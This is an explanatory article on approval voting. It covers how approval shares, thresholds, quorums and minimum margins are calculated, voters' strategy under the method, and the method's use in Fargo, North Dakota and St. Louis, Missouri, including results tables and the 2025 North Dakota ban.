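# Approval voting with quorums, approval thresholds and minimum margins

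## How approval ballots are counted, and three conditions that can be added

In approval voting, each voter may mark any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most marks wins. The ballot can look like the one voters already know, except that "vote for one" becomes "vote for as many as you approve of". Several professional societies choose their officers this way, and two American cities, Fargo in North Dakota and St. Louis in Missouri, have used the method for public office.

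Election rules often require a minimum share of the vote, a minimum turnout or a minimum lead over the runner-up before a result stands. These conditions are easy to interpret when every ballot carries one mark, because the number of votes then equals the number of voters. An approval ballot can carry several marks, so "half the votes" could mean half of all the approvals cast or approvals from half the voters.

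### Where the method came from

The modern proposal for approval voting goes back to Robert Weber, a graduate student at Cornell University in the early 1970s. In *Approval Voting* (1995), Weber traces it to two elections in which he had backed losing candidates. In 1970 the Democratic and liberal Republican nominees for a US Senate seat in New York split the liberal vote, and the Conservative candidate won with 39 percent. A year later a Democrat became mayor of Ithaca with 29.1 percent. The Republican nominee took 28.9 percent, and two independent Republicans together took 31.8 percent. Weber proposed letting people vote for every candidate they found acceptable.

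According to Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn's *Going from Theory to Practice* (2003), Weber was apparently the first to use the name "approval voting", though several other analysts reached the idea independently in the 1970s and Venetians had voted in a similar way in the thirteenth century. Brams, a political scientist, had been studying "negative voting", in which a voter casts one vote either for or against a candidate, when he met Weber at a Cornell workshop in 1976. It soon became clear that the two methods are equivalent in a three-candidate race, because a vote against one candidate has the same effect as approving the other two. Brams began working with Fishburn in 1977. Their first joint article, *Approval Voting* (1978), analysed the method mathematically and is the source of the basic results on how people should fill in such a ballot.

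The latest American proposal is a California initiative that would let primary voters mark every candidate they approve of, with the top two still going on to the general election. California Approves, the campaign group behind it, reports in *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026) that 61 candidates for governor appeared on the June 2026 primary ballot and that the two who advanced had 28 and 24.6 percent of the vote. By November 19 the group had permission to start collecting the 546,651 signatures it needs (Winger, *California Initiative for Approval Voting*, 2026).

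### Adding up the marks

On an approval ballot, a voter may mark any number of candidates. A candidate's approval score is the number of voters who marked that candidate. Suppose 1,000 people vote in a contest between A, B, C and D, and each marks at least one name.

| Candidate | Approval score | Share of the 1,000 ballots | Share of the 1,470 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 | 54.0% | 36.7% |
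| B | 500 | 50.0% | 34.0% |
| C | 310 | 31.0% | 21.1% |
| D | 120 | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| Total | 1,470 | 147.0% | 100.0% |

A wins. The approval share is the approval score divided by the number of ballots cast in that contest. A's approval share is 54 percent, which means that 54 percent of those who voted in the contest accept A. The shares add up to 147 percent because the average ballot carries 1.47 marks.

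A's 37 percent of the marks does not measure how many voters accept A, because it changes when voters change their minds about other candidates. If 200 people who had left D unmarked now mark D, the same 540 people still accept A, but the total rises to 1,670 marks and A's share falls to 32 percent. A candidate whom every voter accepted would hold only a third of the marks if each voter also marked two others.

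Approval shares in real elections can also add up to more than 100 percent. In the March 2025 primary for comptroller of St. Louis, voters cast 33,667 ballots with 41,403 approvals. Donna Baringer had an approval share of 49.6 percent, Darlene Green 48.0 and Celeste Metcalf 25.4, for a total of 123 percent, according to approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025). Baringer received only about 40 percent of all approvals, although almost half the voters approved of her.

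Approval shares are also hard to compare with the percentages of an ordinary election. California Approves compares the 32 percent at which mayoral candidates used to advance in St. Louis to the 57 and 68 percent after the city switched to approval ballots. Some of that rise occurs because a voter who would have marked one name can now also mark another, which raises the shares even if nobody's opinion of any candidate has improved.

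The *Election Terminology Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines approval voting in the usual way but gives "proportional voting" as a synonym. Its entry for proportional voting describes a different count, in which officials divide a voter's votes among the candidates selected, so candidates can end up with fractional votes. Under that count, a ballot marking A and B would give each of them half a vote, and the table above would be wrong. A rule that adopts approval voting by name alone leaves room for this confusion.

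### Second marks, blank ballots and ties

On a choose-one ballot, a second mark is an overvote, which NIST defines as more selections than the maximum allowed. Officials cannot tell which of the two candidates the voter meant, so neither mark counts. An approval ballot raises the maximum to the number of candidates, so an overvote is impossible in that contest. Weber points out that voting machines already have a setting for the maximum. Officials set it to three when three seats on a commission are open, and to the number of candidates for approval voting.

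A voter can also mark nobody, or everybody. Neither ballot changes who is ahead, because each adds the same number to every score. Brams and Fishburn therefore count 2<sup>m</sup> ways to fill in a ballot with m candidates, but only 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 that differ in their effect. With four candidates, there are 16 ways to fill in the ballot and 15 different effects, compared with five ways to fill in a choose-one ballot, including leaving it blank.

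If the rules set a minimum approval share, however, a blank ballot makes it harder for a candidate to reach that minimum, and a fully marked ballot makes it easier. In the example, adding 100 blank ballots lowers A's share from 54 percent to 49.1 percent (540 of 1,100), while adding 100 ballots with all four names marked raises it to 58.2 percent (640 of 1,100). A's lead over B is 40 ballots in both cases. Rule-writers therefore have to decide whether a blank counts as a ballot cast in the contest. The question comes up often because many people who vote for mayor skip the minor offices on the same paper.

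Ties need a separate provision, as Brams and Fishburn noted without proposing one. St. Louis did not include one. The 2020 petition text, reproduced in Electowiki's *STL Approves*, says that the two candidates with the most votes in the primary advance, but it does not cover equal totals. In March 2023 two sitting aldermen, Tina Pihl and Michael Gras, tied for second place in the 9th Ward with 868 votes each. An election commissioner told KSDK, a local television station, that he did not know what would happen if the certified result was still a tie, and a political scientist who had looked at older ordinances thought it might come down to a coin toss. Late-counted ballots broke the tie. Pihl gained seven votes from provisional ballots, which officials hold back until they have confirmed the voter's eligibility, and one from an absentee ballot, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Pihl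 squeaks by Gras for place* (2023). The City of St. Louis' *Ordinance 72075* (2025), in effect since January 22, 2026, added tie procedures to the city's election code.

### Threshold, margin and quorum

An approval threshold is the minimum approval share a candidate needs to win. With a threshold of 50 percent, A qualifies with 54 percent. B, approved on exactly 500 ballots, qualifies if the rule is "at least 50 percent" but falls one ballot short if it is "more than 50 percent". Unlike with choose-one ballots, several candidates can each have the approval of more than half of the voters. The threshold therefore only determines who is eligible to win, and the approval scores still decide the winner. The threshold is a share of ballots; if it were a share of all approval marks, A would need 735 marks and nobody would win.

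Brams and Fishburn allowed for a runoff whenever no candidate had majority approval, but expected runoffs to be rare. Winners of US presidential elections had almost always taken at least 40 percent of the popular vote, and a candidate who is the first choice of 40 percent needs approval from only one in six of the remaining voters to reach half. That requires enough of those voters to mark a second candidate. A ballot with only one candidate marked is called a bullet vote, and where bullet votes are common, approval shares are closer to ordinary vote shares. In the St. Louis comptroller primary, voters marked an average of 1.2 candidates per ballot, and the leader was approved by just under half of voters.

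A minimum margin is the smallest lead, in ballots or in percentage points of ballots, that the first-placed candidate must have over the second. Suppose that out of 1,000 ballots, 540 approve A and 500 approve B. A leads by 40 ballots, or 4 points, and so fails a 5-point minimum, which requires a lead of 50 ballots. A small change in wording can reverse this result. If the rule required "5 percent more votes than the runner-up", A would need 525 votes and would pass.

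Suppose 300 voters marked A and not B, 260 marked B and not A, 240 marked both, and 200 marked neither. A's lead of 40 votes comes entirely from the 560 voters who marked only one of the two. The other 440 ballots, nearly half of the total, do not show which candidate those voters would prefer if they had to choose.

A participation quorum is a minimum number or share of eligible voters who must vote for the result to count. Whether the example meets one depends on the size of the electorate, which the table doesn't give. If 2,400 people were eligible, 1,000 ballots would be a turnout of 41.7 percent, enough for a 40 percent quorum but not a 50 percent one. An approval quorum is measured against the same electorate but counts approvals for a single candidate. A's 540 approvals would be 22.5 percent of those eligible, so A would meet an approval quorum of 20 percent but not one of 25 percent.

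Even a modest quorum can be out of reach when turnout is low. Brams and Fishburn report in their 2003 paper that participation in scientific societies' elections is often far below 50 percent of the membership and sometimes about 10 percent. KSDK reported that citywide turnout in the St. Louis primary with the tied ward was 12.6 percent, so a 40 percent quorum would have voided the whole primary.

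The fallback is whatever the rules prescribe when a candidate or an election misses a threshold, quorum or margin. It may be a runoff, a new vote, an empty seat or the status quo. Without one, officials have to improvise, as they nearly had to in the 9th Ward. They are also left to argue over the denominator if a condition doesn't state its base. Kansas City's *Results of elections* specifies both the fallback and the base for its choose-one ballots. A candidate who receives at least two-thirds of the votes cast for the office in the primary wins outright; otherwise the top two meet in a runoff at the general election. If the same wording were used for approval ballots, the base would be uncertain again. Two-thirds of "votes cast" would be 667 if a vote means a ballot and 980 if it means a mark, and 980 marks would require approval from 98 percent of the voters.

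### The same voters with ranked ballots

Suppose the 5-point margin applies and the fallback is a runoff between A and B. The approval ballots don't show who would win it, because 440 voters approved both candidates or neither. Ranked ballots could show this, because voters put the candidates in order of preference. The usual way to fill a single office from ranked ballots is instant-runoff voting, which Americans call ranked-choice voting. Officials count the first choices. If nobody has more than half, they eliminate the last-placed candidate, transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice, and repeat.

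Here are the 1,000 voters again, this time ranking.

| | First choices | After D's elimination | After C's elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 350 | 470 |
| B | 330 | 390 | 490 |
| C | 220 | 250 | out |
| D | 100 | out | out |
| No remaining choice | 0 | 10 | 40 |

D is eliminated first. Of D's 100 ballots, 60 have B as the next choice, 30 have C, and 10 list nobody else. C is then last with 250 ballots and is eliminated next, with 120 going to A, 100 to B, and 30 to no one. B wins by 490 to 470. NIST calls the 40 ballots with no remaining choice "exhausted". B has a majority only if they are excluded, with 51 percent of the ballots still in the count but 49 percent of all ballots cast.

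So A wins on approval ballots and B wins on ranked ones, even though voters' opinions are the same. Of the 440 voters who had marked both A and B or neither, 230 ranked B higher, 170 ranked A higher and 40 ranked neither. Approval ballots could not record those preferences. The example also shows that the size of a minimum margin can change the winner. A leads by 4 points, so A takes office if the minimum is 3 points. If it is 5 points, there is a runoff, and B takes office if people vote as they ranked.

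In an approval count, each polling place can add up its own marks and send in one number per candidate, and the city adds those numbers together. In an instant-runoff count, officials don't know whose ballots to transfer until the first choices from every polling place are in, and they then need the order of names on each ballot. Precincts can still scan ranked ballots and tally first choices locally, but the final rounds depend on pooled records. An advocacy handout on the Utah legislature's website, also titled *Approval Voting*, overstates this by asserting that ranked ballots cannot be counted in precincts at all. Brams and Fishburn recount that the American Mathematical Society adopted approval voting for some of its offices in 1992, partly because counting ranked ballots by hand had proved too onerous under a transfer system closely related to instant runoff. San Francisco's 2019 audit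 trial explored the separate problems of checking a finished count in a ranked contest.

### Where the voter draws the line

A mark for A adds one to A's score and changes no other score, so marking your favourite can never make that favourite lose. Under instant-runoff voting, ranking a candidate higher can change the order of elimination and make that candidate lose, which Brams and Fishburn criticize as a defect.

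One way of filling in a ballot dominates another if its outcome is at least as good for the voter whatever everybody else does, and better in at least one case. Brams and Fishburn proved in their 1978 article that an approval ballot is undominated exactly when it marks all of the voter's most-liked candidates and none of the least-liked. This leaves the harder question of which candidates in between to mark.

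If 41 voters in the example who marked only A but could live with B also mark B, B finishes with 541 approvals and A loses by one. If C had been the real threat, the same 41 marks might have kept C from winning. Weber gives a formula for weighing the two possibilities. Let u<sub>i</sub> be how much the voter values a win by candidate i, and p<sub>ij</sub> the chance that a near-tie, if there is one, will be between i and j. Under this formula, the voter should mark candidate i when the sum of p<sub>ij</sub>(u<sub>i</sub> − u<sub>j</sub>) over all rivals j is positive.

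Suppose a voter values three candidates at 10, 5 and 0. If the chance of a near-tie is 0.7 between the first two, 0.2 between the first and third, and 0.1 between the last two, the middle candidate's sum is 0.7 × (−5) + 0.1 × 5 = −3, so the voter should not mark that candidate. If the 0.7 and the 0.1 are swapped, the sum is +3 and the voter should. A voter with no idea which race will be close should mark every candidate they value above the average of the field.

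Choosing how many candidates to approve is hard because the best choice depends on what like-minded voters do. In one of Weber's examples, 30 percent of voters value three candidates at 10, 9 and 0, another 30 percent at 9, 10 and 0, and the last 40 percent at 0, 0 and 10. If everyone marks only their favourite, the third candidate wins with 40 percent, although 60 percent of voters put that candidate last. If the first group marks both of the candidates it likes and the second group marks only its favourite, the second candidate wins with 60 percent. Each of these groups would prefer that the other mark both. Weber and the economist Roger Myerson showed that, once voters respond correctly to accurate polls, approval voting has no stable outcome in which the third candidate is the only likely winner, whereas choose-one voting has one.

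Occasionally a voter does better by leaving out a candidate he or she prefers to one already marked. Brams and Fishburn give a contrived example in which a voter ranks four candidates a, b, c, d. Some of the other voters like a and b equally and prefer them to c and d, while the rest like c and d equally and prefer them to a and b. The others' marks leave a tied with b and c tied with d. The voter's best ballot is then likely to be a and c, because it breaks either tie in favor of the candidate he or she prefers. Under a mild assumption about which candidates are likely to be in contention, Weber finds that a voter who marks one candidate should also mark every candidate he or she likes better, and so has only to decide how far down the ranking to go.

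The difficulty disappears for a two-level voter, who finds some candidates acceptable and the others not, with no finer preferences. Brams and Fishburn proved that such a voter's single best ballot, however others vote, is the sincere one that marks every acceptable candidate. Among methods that use one ballot and no ranking, only approval voting has this property for every two-level voter. If all voters are like this, no rival would beat the winner head to head. In the running example, two-level voters who marked both A and B, or neither, would have been indifferent between them, and A would have won a runoff by 300 to 260. The ranked ballots put B ahead because those voters did have a preference.

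These results all apply to a single ballot won by the highest score. Brams and Fishburn conceded that one of their assumptions can fail when a second ballot follows. Suppose A has 540 approvals, B has 500 and C has 499, and A's lead falls short of a 5-point minimum margin, so the top two go to a runoff. Two voters who like C best, then B, then A, have marked only B. When they also mark C, C rises to 501 and replaces B in the runoff. If A would beat C but lose to B, the extra marks change the winner from B to A, the candidate those two voters like least.

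Under a participation quorum, casting a ballot can hurt the voter who casts it. With 2,400 people eligible and a 50 percent quorum, the result is void with 1,199 ballots and valid with 1,200. If A is leading, the 1,200th ballot can make A win even if it approves only A's opponents. Someone who prefers the fallback to a win by A may do better not to vote.

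## Fargo, 2018 to 2025: the most approvals wins

Fargo, the largest city in North Dakota, was the first American city to elect its officials by approval voting. It used the method in June of 2020, 2022 and 2024, with no threshold, quorum or minimum margin. State lawmakers banned the method in 2025.

Fargo's problem was crowded ballots. In April 2015, six people ran for one seat on the city commission, and Tony Gehrig won with 3,181 votes on 14,591 ballots, or 21.8 percent. In June 2016, 11 people ran for two seats. Each voter could mark two names, and Tony Grindberg and John Strand won with marks on 30.4 and 28.1 percent of the ballots. These figures come from *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page by Reform Fargo, the local group that campaigned for the change. The official 2016 percentages were lower, at 16 and 15 percent, because the state divides a candidate's votes by all the marks in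 the contest. Both 2016 winners said they were uncomfortable winning with so few votes, according to *Approval voting in Fargo* (2024) by Institute H21, a Czech research group that promotes its own multiple-vote method.

Grindberg and Gehrig proposed a task force on elections, which met ten times in public and recommended approval voting. It also considered instant-runoff voting, but Jed Limke, a member who later led Reform Fargo, told MPR News (*Vote for everyone you like*, 2022) that he gave up on ranked ballots after struggling to explain how the count works. In December 2017 the city commission refused to put the task force's proposals to a vote, so Reform Fargo collected signatures, handing in 2,000 when it needed 1,411.

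Before the referendum, the Center for Election Science, a national group that promotes approval voting, commissioned a poll of 200 residents. It found 43 percent in favor, 21 percent against and 36 percent unsure (*Poll Shows Fargo Residents Support Approval Voting 2:1*). The measure passed on November 6, 2018, by 30,092 votes to 17,282, or 63.5 percent (Oxendahl 2025, *Approval Voting in North Dakota*). Whitney Oxendahl, who had gathered signatures for the measure, notes that the existing ballot machines could count the new ballots at no extra cost.

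### The rule in the charter

The measure added a short article to the city charter, and Reform Fargo's *Initiative Petition to the City Auditor, City of Fargo, North Dakota* gives the full text. Voters may vote for all the candidates they approve of, and the candidates with the most votes win until every seat is filled. The ballot must carry the instruction "Vote for ALL the names you approve of". The article doesn't mention ties.

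The charter requires officials to calculate each candidate's percentage as "the number of votes for that candidate divided by the total ballots cast". This is close to the approval share, which leaves out people who skipped the contest. Fargo votes on the same day as the state's party primaries, so someone who votes only for governor still counts in the charter's denominator and lowers every city candidate's percentage. According to Reform Fargo, the charter uses total ballots because the county's equipment couldn't report how many people had voted in a particular race, and because the group wanted the figures to show how many voters skip minor races.

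Fargo used approval voting to elect the mayor, city commissioners and municipal judge. School board and park board races appeared on the same ballot but kept their old limits on how many candidates a voter could choose.

### Three elections

Seven candidates ran in each of the contests below. The 2020 shares are each candidate's approvals divided by the corrected ballot count, 23,819. The other columns come from approval.vote's *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) and *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024), which use estimates of 15,090 and 14,781 ballots respectively.

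| Place | Commission 2020, two seats | Mayor 2022 | Commission 2024, two seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John Strand, 44% | Tim Mahoney, 64.6% | Michelle Turnberg, 46.3% |
| 2 | Arlette Preston, 42% | Arlette Preston, 32.1% | John Strand, 44.5% |
| 3 | Tony Grindberg, 39% | Shannon Roers Jones, 24.6% | Al Carlson, 38.9% |
| 4 | Ed Krystosek, 16% | Hukun Dabar, 18.1% | Arlette Preston, 37.6% |
| 5 | Doug Rymph, 14% | Michael Borgie, 9.0% | Anna Johnson, 24.0% |
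| 6 | Bradford Scaffer, 13% | Sheri Fercho, 6.1% | Delson Saintal, 16.1% |
| 7 | Ritchell Aboah, 12% | Dustin Elliott, 3.8% | Nathan Pullen, 12.7% |
| Approvals per ballot | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Grindberg, who had helped set up the task force, lost his seat in the first election held under the voting method it recommended. He finished about 700 votes behind Preston.

In 2022, 15 candidates also ran for two commission seats. *Approval voting in Fargo North Dakota, St.Louis Missouri, and versus IRV* (Smith, 2022) reports that Denise Kolpack and Dave Piepkorn won with 42.5 and 38.7 percent, and that voters marked 3.1 names on average. The old rules allowed at most two marks.

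In the three elections, only Mahoney won with approvals from more than half the voters, so a 50 percent approval threshold would have left all six commission seats unfilled. A minimum margin of 5 points between the last winner and the first loser would have left Preston's seat unfilled in 2020, when she led Grindberg by about 3 points, but not Strand's in 2024, when he led Carlson by 5.6.

According to Reform Fargo, if the fallback had been a runoff, the law would have required the city to wait at least 95 days to hold it. The group opposed runoffs because a longer campaign favors candidates with money.

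### Two sets of percentages

The city never officially published the percentages that its charter required, according to Institute H21. The state's election website kept dividing by total marks instead of ballots, so it listed Strand's 2020 result as 24 percent. An official in the Secretary of State's office told MPR News that dividing by ballots would represent support most accurately. The state's method also understates support in ordinary two-seat races. In an example from Reform Fargo, 10,000 voters all mark the same two candidates, and the state would report each at 50 percent.

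Advocates wrongly credited Strand and Preston with 55 and 53 percent in 2020, which would have given both majority approval. Those shares were based on a total of 18,805 ballots, which Institute H21 traced to the minutes of a city commission meeting. The city auditor, Steven Sprague, confirmed to the institute that the number was preliminary. Its researchers then matched the precincts in the city results with the county's turnout records, added up the ballots and got 23,819. By then the higher shares had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, on FiveThirtyEight and on Ballotpedia. The Center for Election Science corrected its article in March 2024, but Reform Fargo's page still lists the old shares.

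The estimate for 2022 is uncertain too. *Fargo's Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly* (Hamlin 2022, revised by the center in 2024) gives averages of 1.37 approvals per ballot for mayor and 2.90 for the commission. Dividing the known totals of approvals by those averages gives about 17,500 ballots for one race and 16,000 for the other, although both races were on the same ballot. Mahoney has a majority with either number, since even 17,500 ballots would give him about 56 percent.

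Both sides in the later fight over approval voting used whichever percentage suited them. Doug Sharbono, a Fargo resident who wanted the method banned, told the legislature in 2025 that the 2022 commission winners had only 13.86 and 12.58 percent, which are shares of marks. Kolpack, one of those winners, testified that she had won with 43 percent, a share of ballots. Ben Welte, a resident who opposed the ban, compared the 18 and 16 percent that won in 2018 with the 44 and 45 percent that won in 2024, but the 2018 figures are shares of marks and the 2024 figures are shares of ballots. Measured in ballots, the 2018 winners had 32.8 and 30.2 percent by Reform Fargo's count. The winners' support therefore rose by roughly 10 to 15 points after Fargo adopted approval voting, about half the rise that Welte's comparison suggests.

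### Did voters understand the ballot?

Most of the evidence comes from one survey, which Raleigh reports in *Fargo’s First Approval Voting Election* (2020). The Center for Election Science and the polling firm Change Research questioned 505 likely voters in Fargo from June 3 to 8, 2020, during an election held entirely by mail. Of those asked, 71 percent called approval voting easy, 62 percent liked it, and 69 percent felt they could vote for their favorite without worrying about electability. The last figure was 81 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. Only 30 percent said they had considered more candidates than usual.

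These are opinions about the ballot, collected by an organization that wanted the method to succeed, and the published results include no test of whether people knew how the count worked. Some respondents may not have voted yet, since the survey closed the day before the election. Still, 71 percent is hard to reconcile with widespread confusion, and the city auditor said in 2022 that his office had received few calls about the method.

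Sharbono, by contrast, testified that while canvassing in 2022 he met many people who didn't know which races used approval voting, and that many votes in other races were lost because people marked too many names. He gave no count of the lost votes, but the mistake is plausible, because a voter who has just marked five people for the commission can easily do the same for the school board, where a limit still applies. Publishing the number of overvotes in the school and park board races before and after 2020 would show how often it happened. He also complained that the ballot had only two write-in lines, although the charter let him vote for as many people as he liked.

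### Can a second choice defeat the first?

Jeanne Massey made the main objection to approval voting in an interview with MPR News. Massey, who directed FairVote Minnesota, a group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, argued that voters have an incentive to mark only one name because marking their second choice can defeat their first. If enough voters mark only one name, approval voting works like choose-one voting. Ranking a second choice on an instant-runoff ballot can't hurt the first in this way.

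Steven Hill, a co-founder of FairVote, made this argument before a 2022 referendum in Seattle. Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for approval voting, quotes him at length to rebut him. Hill cites a poll in which 60 percent of Fargo's voters marked only one candidate for mayor in 2022, and a study in which 24 percent of voters said they had held back for fear of hurting their favorite. In the passage Smith quotes, Hill doesn't give the sponsors or sample sizes. He also quotes the candidates Mahoney, who said he would bet that every candidate was telling people to vote just once, and Roers Jones, who said that voting only for her was the most effective way to elect her. Mike Montplaisir, who ran the county's elections, said he had marked one name himself.

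Limke answers that a bullet vote is a legitimate use of the ballot, and that people should mark one candidate if they believe in only one and two if they would be happy with either. Smith argues that the candidates' advice was wrong for many voters. Someone who liked Dabar best and Mahoney second had little to lose by marking both, because Dabar was never going to win and the extra mark could help Mahoney against Preston. A single mark could make sense for a supporter of Mahoney or Preston. Weber's formula is based on this reasoning. Smith adds that a simple model of voters who follow the formula predicts between 1.4 and 1.9 marks per ballot, and the actual average was 1.59.

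That average can't settle the argument, because very different sets of ballots could produce it. Suppose all 15,090 ballots in the mayor's race carried at least one mark. The 23,923 approvals then include 8,833 additional marks. If these were spread as widely as possible, 8,833 people marked two names and 41 percent cast bullet votes. If they all came from people who marked all seven names, fewer than 1,500 people would account for them, and 90 percent of the ballots would be bullet votes. Hill's 60 percent falls within that range. With Hamlin's lower average of 1.37, the minimum share of bullet votes would be 63 percent. A count of ballots by number of marks would settle the question, but Smith didn't have the individual ballots, and no one else in the dispute has produced such a count.

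The totals show that none of Mahoney's rivals lost because their supporters also approved him. He had more than twice as many approvals as Preston, so even if all her supporters had marked him too, he would still have won without their approvals. The same is true for the supporters of each of the other candidates.

The commission races were closer. If about 700 of Grindberg's supporters in 2020 also marked Preston, he lost his seat because of those marks. In 2024, the same effect would have required about 830 of Carlson's supporters to mark Strand. The old ballot carried a similar risk, because a voter's second vote could help elect a rival of their favorite. Raleigh puts the average in 2018 at 1.6 marks out of a possible two, so some people were already leaving votes unused before approval voting.

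In comments filed with the Colorado Secretary of State, the Center for Election Science responded to the charge of bullet voting by noting that approvals per ballot rise with the number of candidates. Fargo fits this pattern, with an average of 3.1 approvals per ballot in the 15-candidate race and about two in the seven-candidate commission races. Campaign messages also differed. The mayoral candidates advised people to vote for only one candidate, but Kolpack testified that in the larger race she had asked people to add her to their list of acceptable candidates, which makes sense only if they are willing to mark several.

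Outside Fargo, the record is less favorable to advocates. Dartmouth College students elected their student body president by approval voting from 2011 to 2016. In 2014 and 2016, more than 80 percent of voters marked only one candidate, and the winners had approvals from less than 40 percent. That is close to what the objection predicts. In the Mathematical Association of America's five-candidate presidential election of 1987, 79 percent of voters marked only one candidate, and the winner had approvals from 32 percent.

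Dartmouth's alumni used approval voting to fill seats on the college's board of trustees until 2009, when they voted 82 to 18 percent to replace it with runoff elections. That result doesn't show how many of them had been casting bullet votes. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, dropped approval voting in 2002 after 15 years. Its executive director said that few members were using it and that it no longer seemed necessary, according to Brams and Fishburn's 2003 paper. Members who feared that approving others would hurt their first choice would vote for only one candidate, but so would members who had heard of only one. Their ballots would look the same, though only the second group would be content with the result.

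Fargo voters approved an average of 1.6 candidates for mayor, compared with the mathematicians' 1.3, and the averages for the commission were higher still. Three elections are too few to show whether voters would have increasingly approved only one candidate as they got used to the method.

### The state ban

The legislature first tried to ban approval voting in 2023, with House Bill 1273. Governor Doug Burgum, a Republican like the bill's sponsor, vetoed it, calling it "an egregious example of state overreach" (MPR News, *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system*, 2026). An attempt to override the veto failed in the Senate.

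Representative Ben Koppelman returned in January 2025 with House Bill 1297. In committee on February 14, a motion to recommend the bill tied five to five, and a second vote three minutes later passed six to four after one member, Karen Karls, changed sides, according to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025). The full House then passed the bill 75 to 16 and the Senate 38 to 8. Kelly Armstrong, who had succeeded Burgum as governor, signed it on April 16.

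The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) prohibits approval voting and ranked-choice voting in elections or nominations for any local, state or federal office, and voids conflicting local ordinances. No North Dakota government was using ranked ballots. The law's definition of approval voting follows the Fargo charter almost word for word, including the phrase about filling all necessary seats. Read literally, the definition covers an election in which the candidates with the most approvals win outright, but it is less clear whether it covers one that adds an approval threshold.

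Koppelman began his testimony with FairVote's objection that approval ballots can dilute the vote for a voter's chosen candidate. He added that the method encourages candidates either to ask for bullet votes or to hide their positions to avoid losing second approvals, and that voters end up with less principled officials. He also noted that without a runoff, Fargo voters got no second look at a smaller field. He told MPR News that the method also raised an equal protection issue, because people in Fargo could vote for several candidates and people elsewhere could not. His opponents replied that other towns already elect their councils under different rules, some by ward and some citywide.

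Michael Howe, the Secretary of State, wanted a single system for the whole state. In testimony to the Senate, Howe (2025) conceded that Fargo's method "alone has not created any administration problems". But he worried that one town might someday use approval ballots while a county used ranked ones, since the state's equipment couldn't count both on a sheet that also carried ordinary contests. The ranked contests were the problem, as Fargo had already put approval and ordinary contests on the same sheet three times. Josh Daniels, a former county clerk in Utah, had told the House committee that his office had counted ranked and ordinary contests on the same ballots with its existing machines.

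A ban on ranked ballots alone would have met Howe's practical concern. Koppelman objected to approval voting itself, and the city's defenders answered mainly by arguing for local control. Mahoney, still mayor, pointed out that residents could petition to repeal the method and hadn't tried to.

### The 2026 election

On June 9, 2026, Fargo voted under the old rules, with one vote for mayor and up to two for the two open commission seats. Before the election, Andrew Eggers, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, warned in MPR News that with five candidates for mayor there was a real risk of electing someone with little support. That didn't happen, as Josh Boschee won with 10,103 of 21,627 votes (46.7 percent) and Turnberg came second with 27.7 percent, according to the official totals reproduced in *North Dakota Election Results*.

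Boschee's 46.7 percent can't be compared directly with Mahoney's 64.6 percent in 2022, because nobody knows how many of the other 53 percent of voters would also have approved of Boschee. He might well have passed 50 percent under approval voting.

The commission results are easier to compare, because the city elected two people at a time under both rules.

| Year | Marks allowed | Candidates | Winners' share of ballots | Winners' share of marks |
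|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 11 | 30.4% and 28.1% | 16% and 15% |
| 2018 | 2 | 9 | 32.8% and 30.2% | 18% and 16% |
| 2020 | any number | 7 | 44% and 42% | 24% and 23% |
| 2022 | any number | 15 | 42.5% and 38.7% | 14% and 13% |
| 2024 | any number | 7 | 46.3% and 44.5% | 21% and 20% |
| 2026 | 2 | 8 | about 31% and 30% | 18% and 17% |

The published 2026 results give no ballot total for the city, so the winners' shares of ballots are their votes divided by the number of people who voted for mayor. Chad Peterson received 6,694 votes and Nikkie Gullickson 6,512. Gehrig, whose win with 22 percent in 2015 started the discussion, came third, 511 votes behind Gullickson.

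## St. Louis since 2021: an approval primary and a two-candidate runoff

St. Louis uses approval ballots only to choose finalists. In a March primary, voters mark as many candidates as they like. The two candidates with the most approvals advance to an April runoff, in which each voter has one vote. The city has elected two mayors this way. The individual ballot records from 2025 are public and, unlike Fargo's totals, show which candidates people marked together.

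### Proposition D

St. Louis is overwhelmingly Democratic, so the winner of the March Democratic primary used to almost always win the April general election, according to the Southeast Missourian's *St. Louis voters approve nonpartisan elections*. In 2017 Lyda Krewson, a white moderate, won that primary with 32 percent, narrowly beating three prominent African-American candidates (MCI Maps' *“Approval Voting” in the St. Louis Mayoral Election*). Tishaura Jones had 30 percent. Krewson then won the general election with 67.5 percent.

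A local group, STL Approves, submitted 20,026 signatures for a new voting system, more than twice the 9,844 it needed. The Board of Aldermen declined to enact the measure, so it went on the ballot as Proposition D on November 3, 2020, and passed with 68.15 percent of the vote, 87,369 to 40,833. These figures come from Ballotpedia's *St. Louis, Missouri, Proposition D, Approval Voting Initiative (November 2020)*. The measure covers the mayor, the comptroller, the president of the Board of Aldermen and the aldermen. It replaced the party primaries with a single open one, let voters mark any number of candidates, and sent two candidates to a runoff, so any difference between the 2017 election and later ones could come from any of these changes.

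Rasheen Aldridge, then a state representative, supported the measure, arguing that nobody has a mandate to govern when 60 percent of voters chose someone else. The city's African American Aldermanic Caucus opposed it, saying that officials would throw out ballots with neither finalist marked "to manufacture a faux majority". Ballots are set aside this way in instant-runoff voting, which the caucus mentioned by name, but in St. Louis people who marked neither finalist can vote again in April. The caucus was right, though, that a majority in a two-candidate race may include many people who wanted neither candidate.

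### Two elections for mayor

Jones and Cara Spencer, an alderwoman, were the finalists both times, and each won once.

| Year and candidate | Approvals in March | Approval share | Votes in April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: Tishaura Jones | 25,388 | 57.0% | 30,166 | 51.7% |
| Cara Spencer | 20,659 | 46.4% | 27,865 | 47.8% |
| Lewis Reed | 17,186 | 38.6% | | |
| Andrew Jones | 6,428 | 14.4% | | |
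| 2025: Cara Spencer | 23,826 | 68.2% | 32,162 | 64.1% |
| Tishaura Jones | 11,612 | 33.2% | 17,974 | 35.8% |
| Michael Butler | 8,701 | 24.9% | | |
| Andrew Jones | 4,769 | 13.6% | | |

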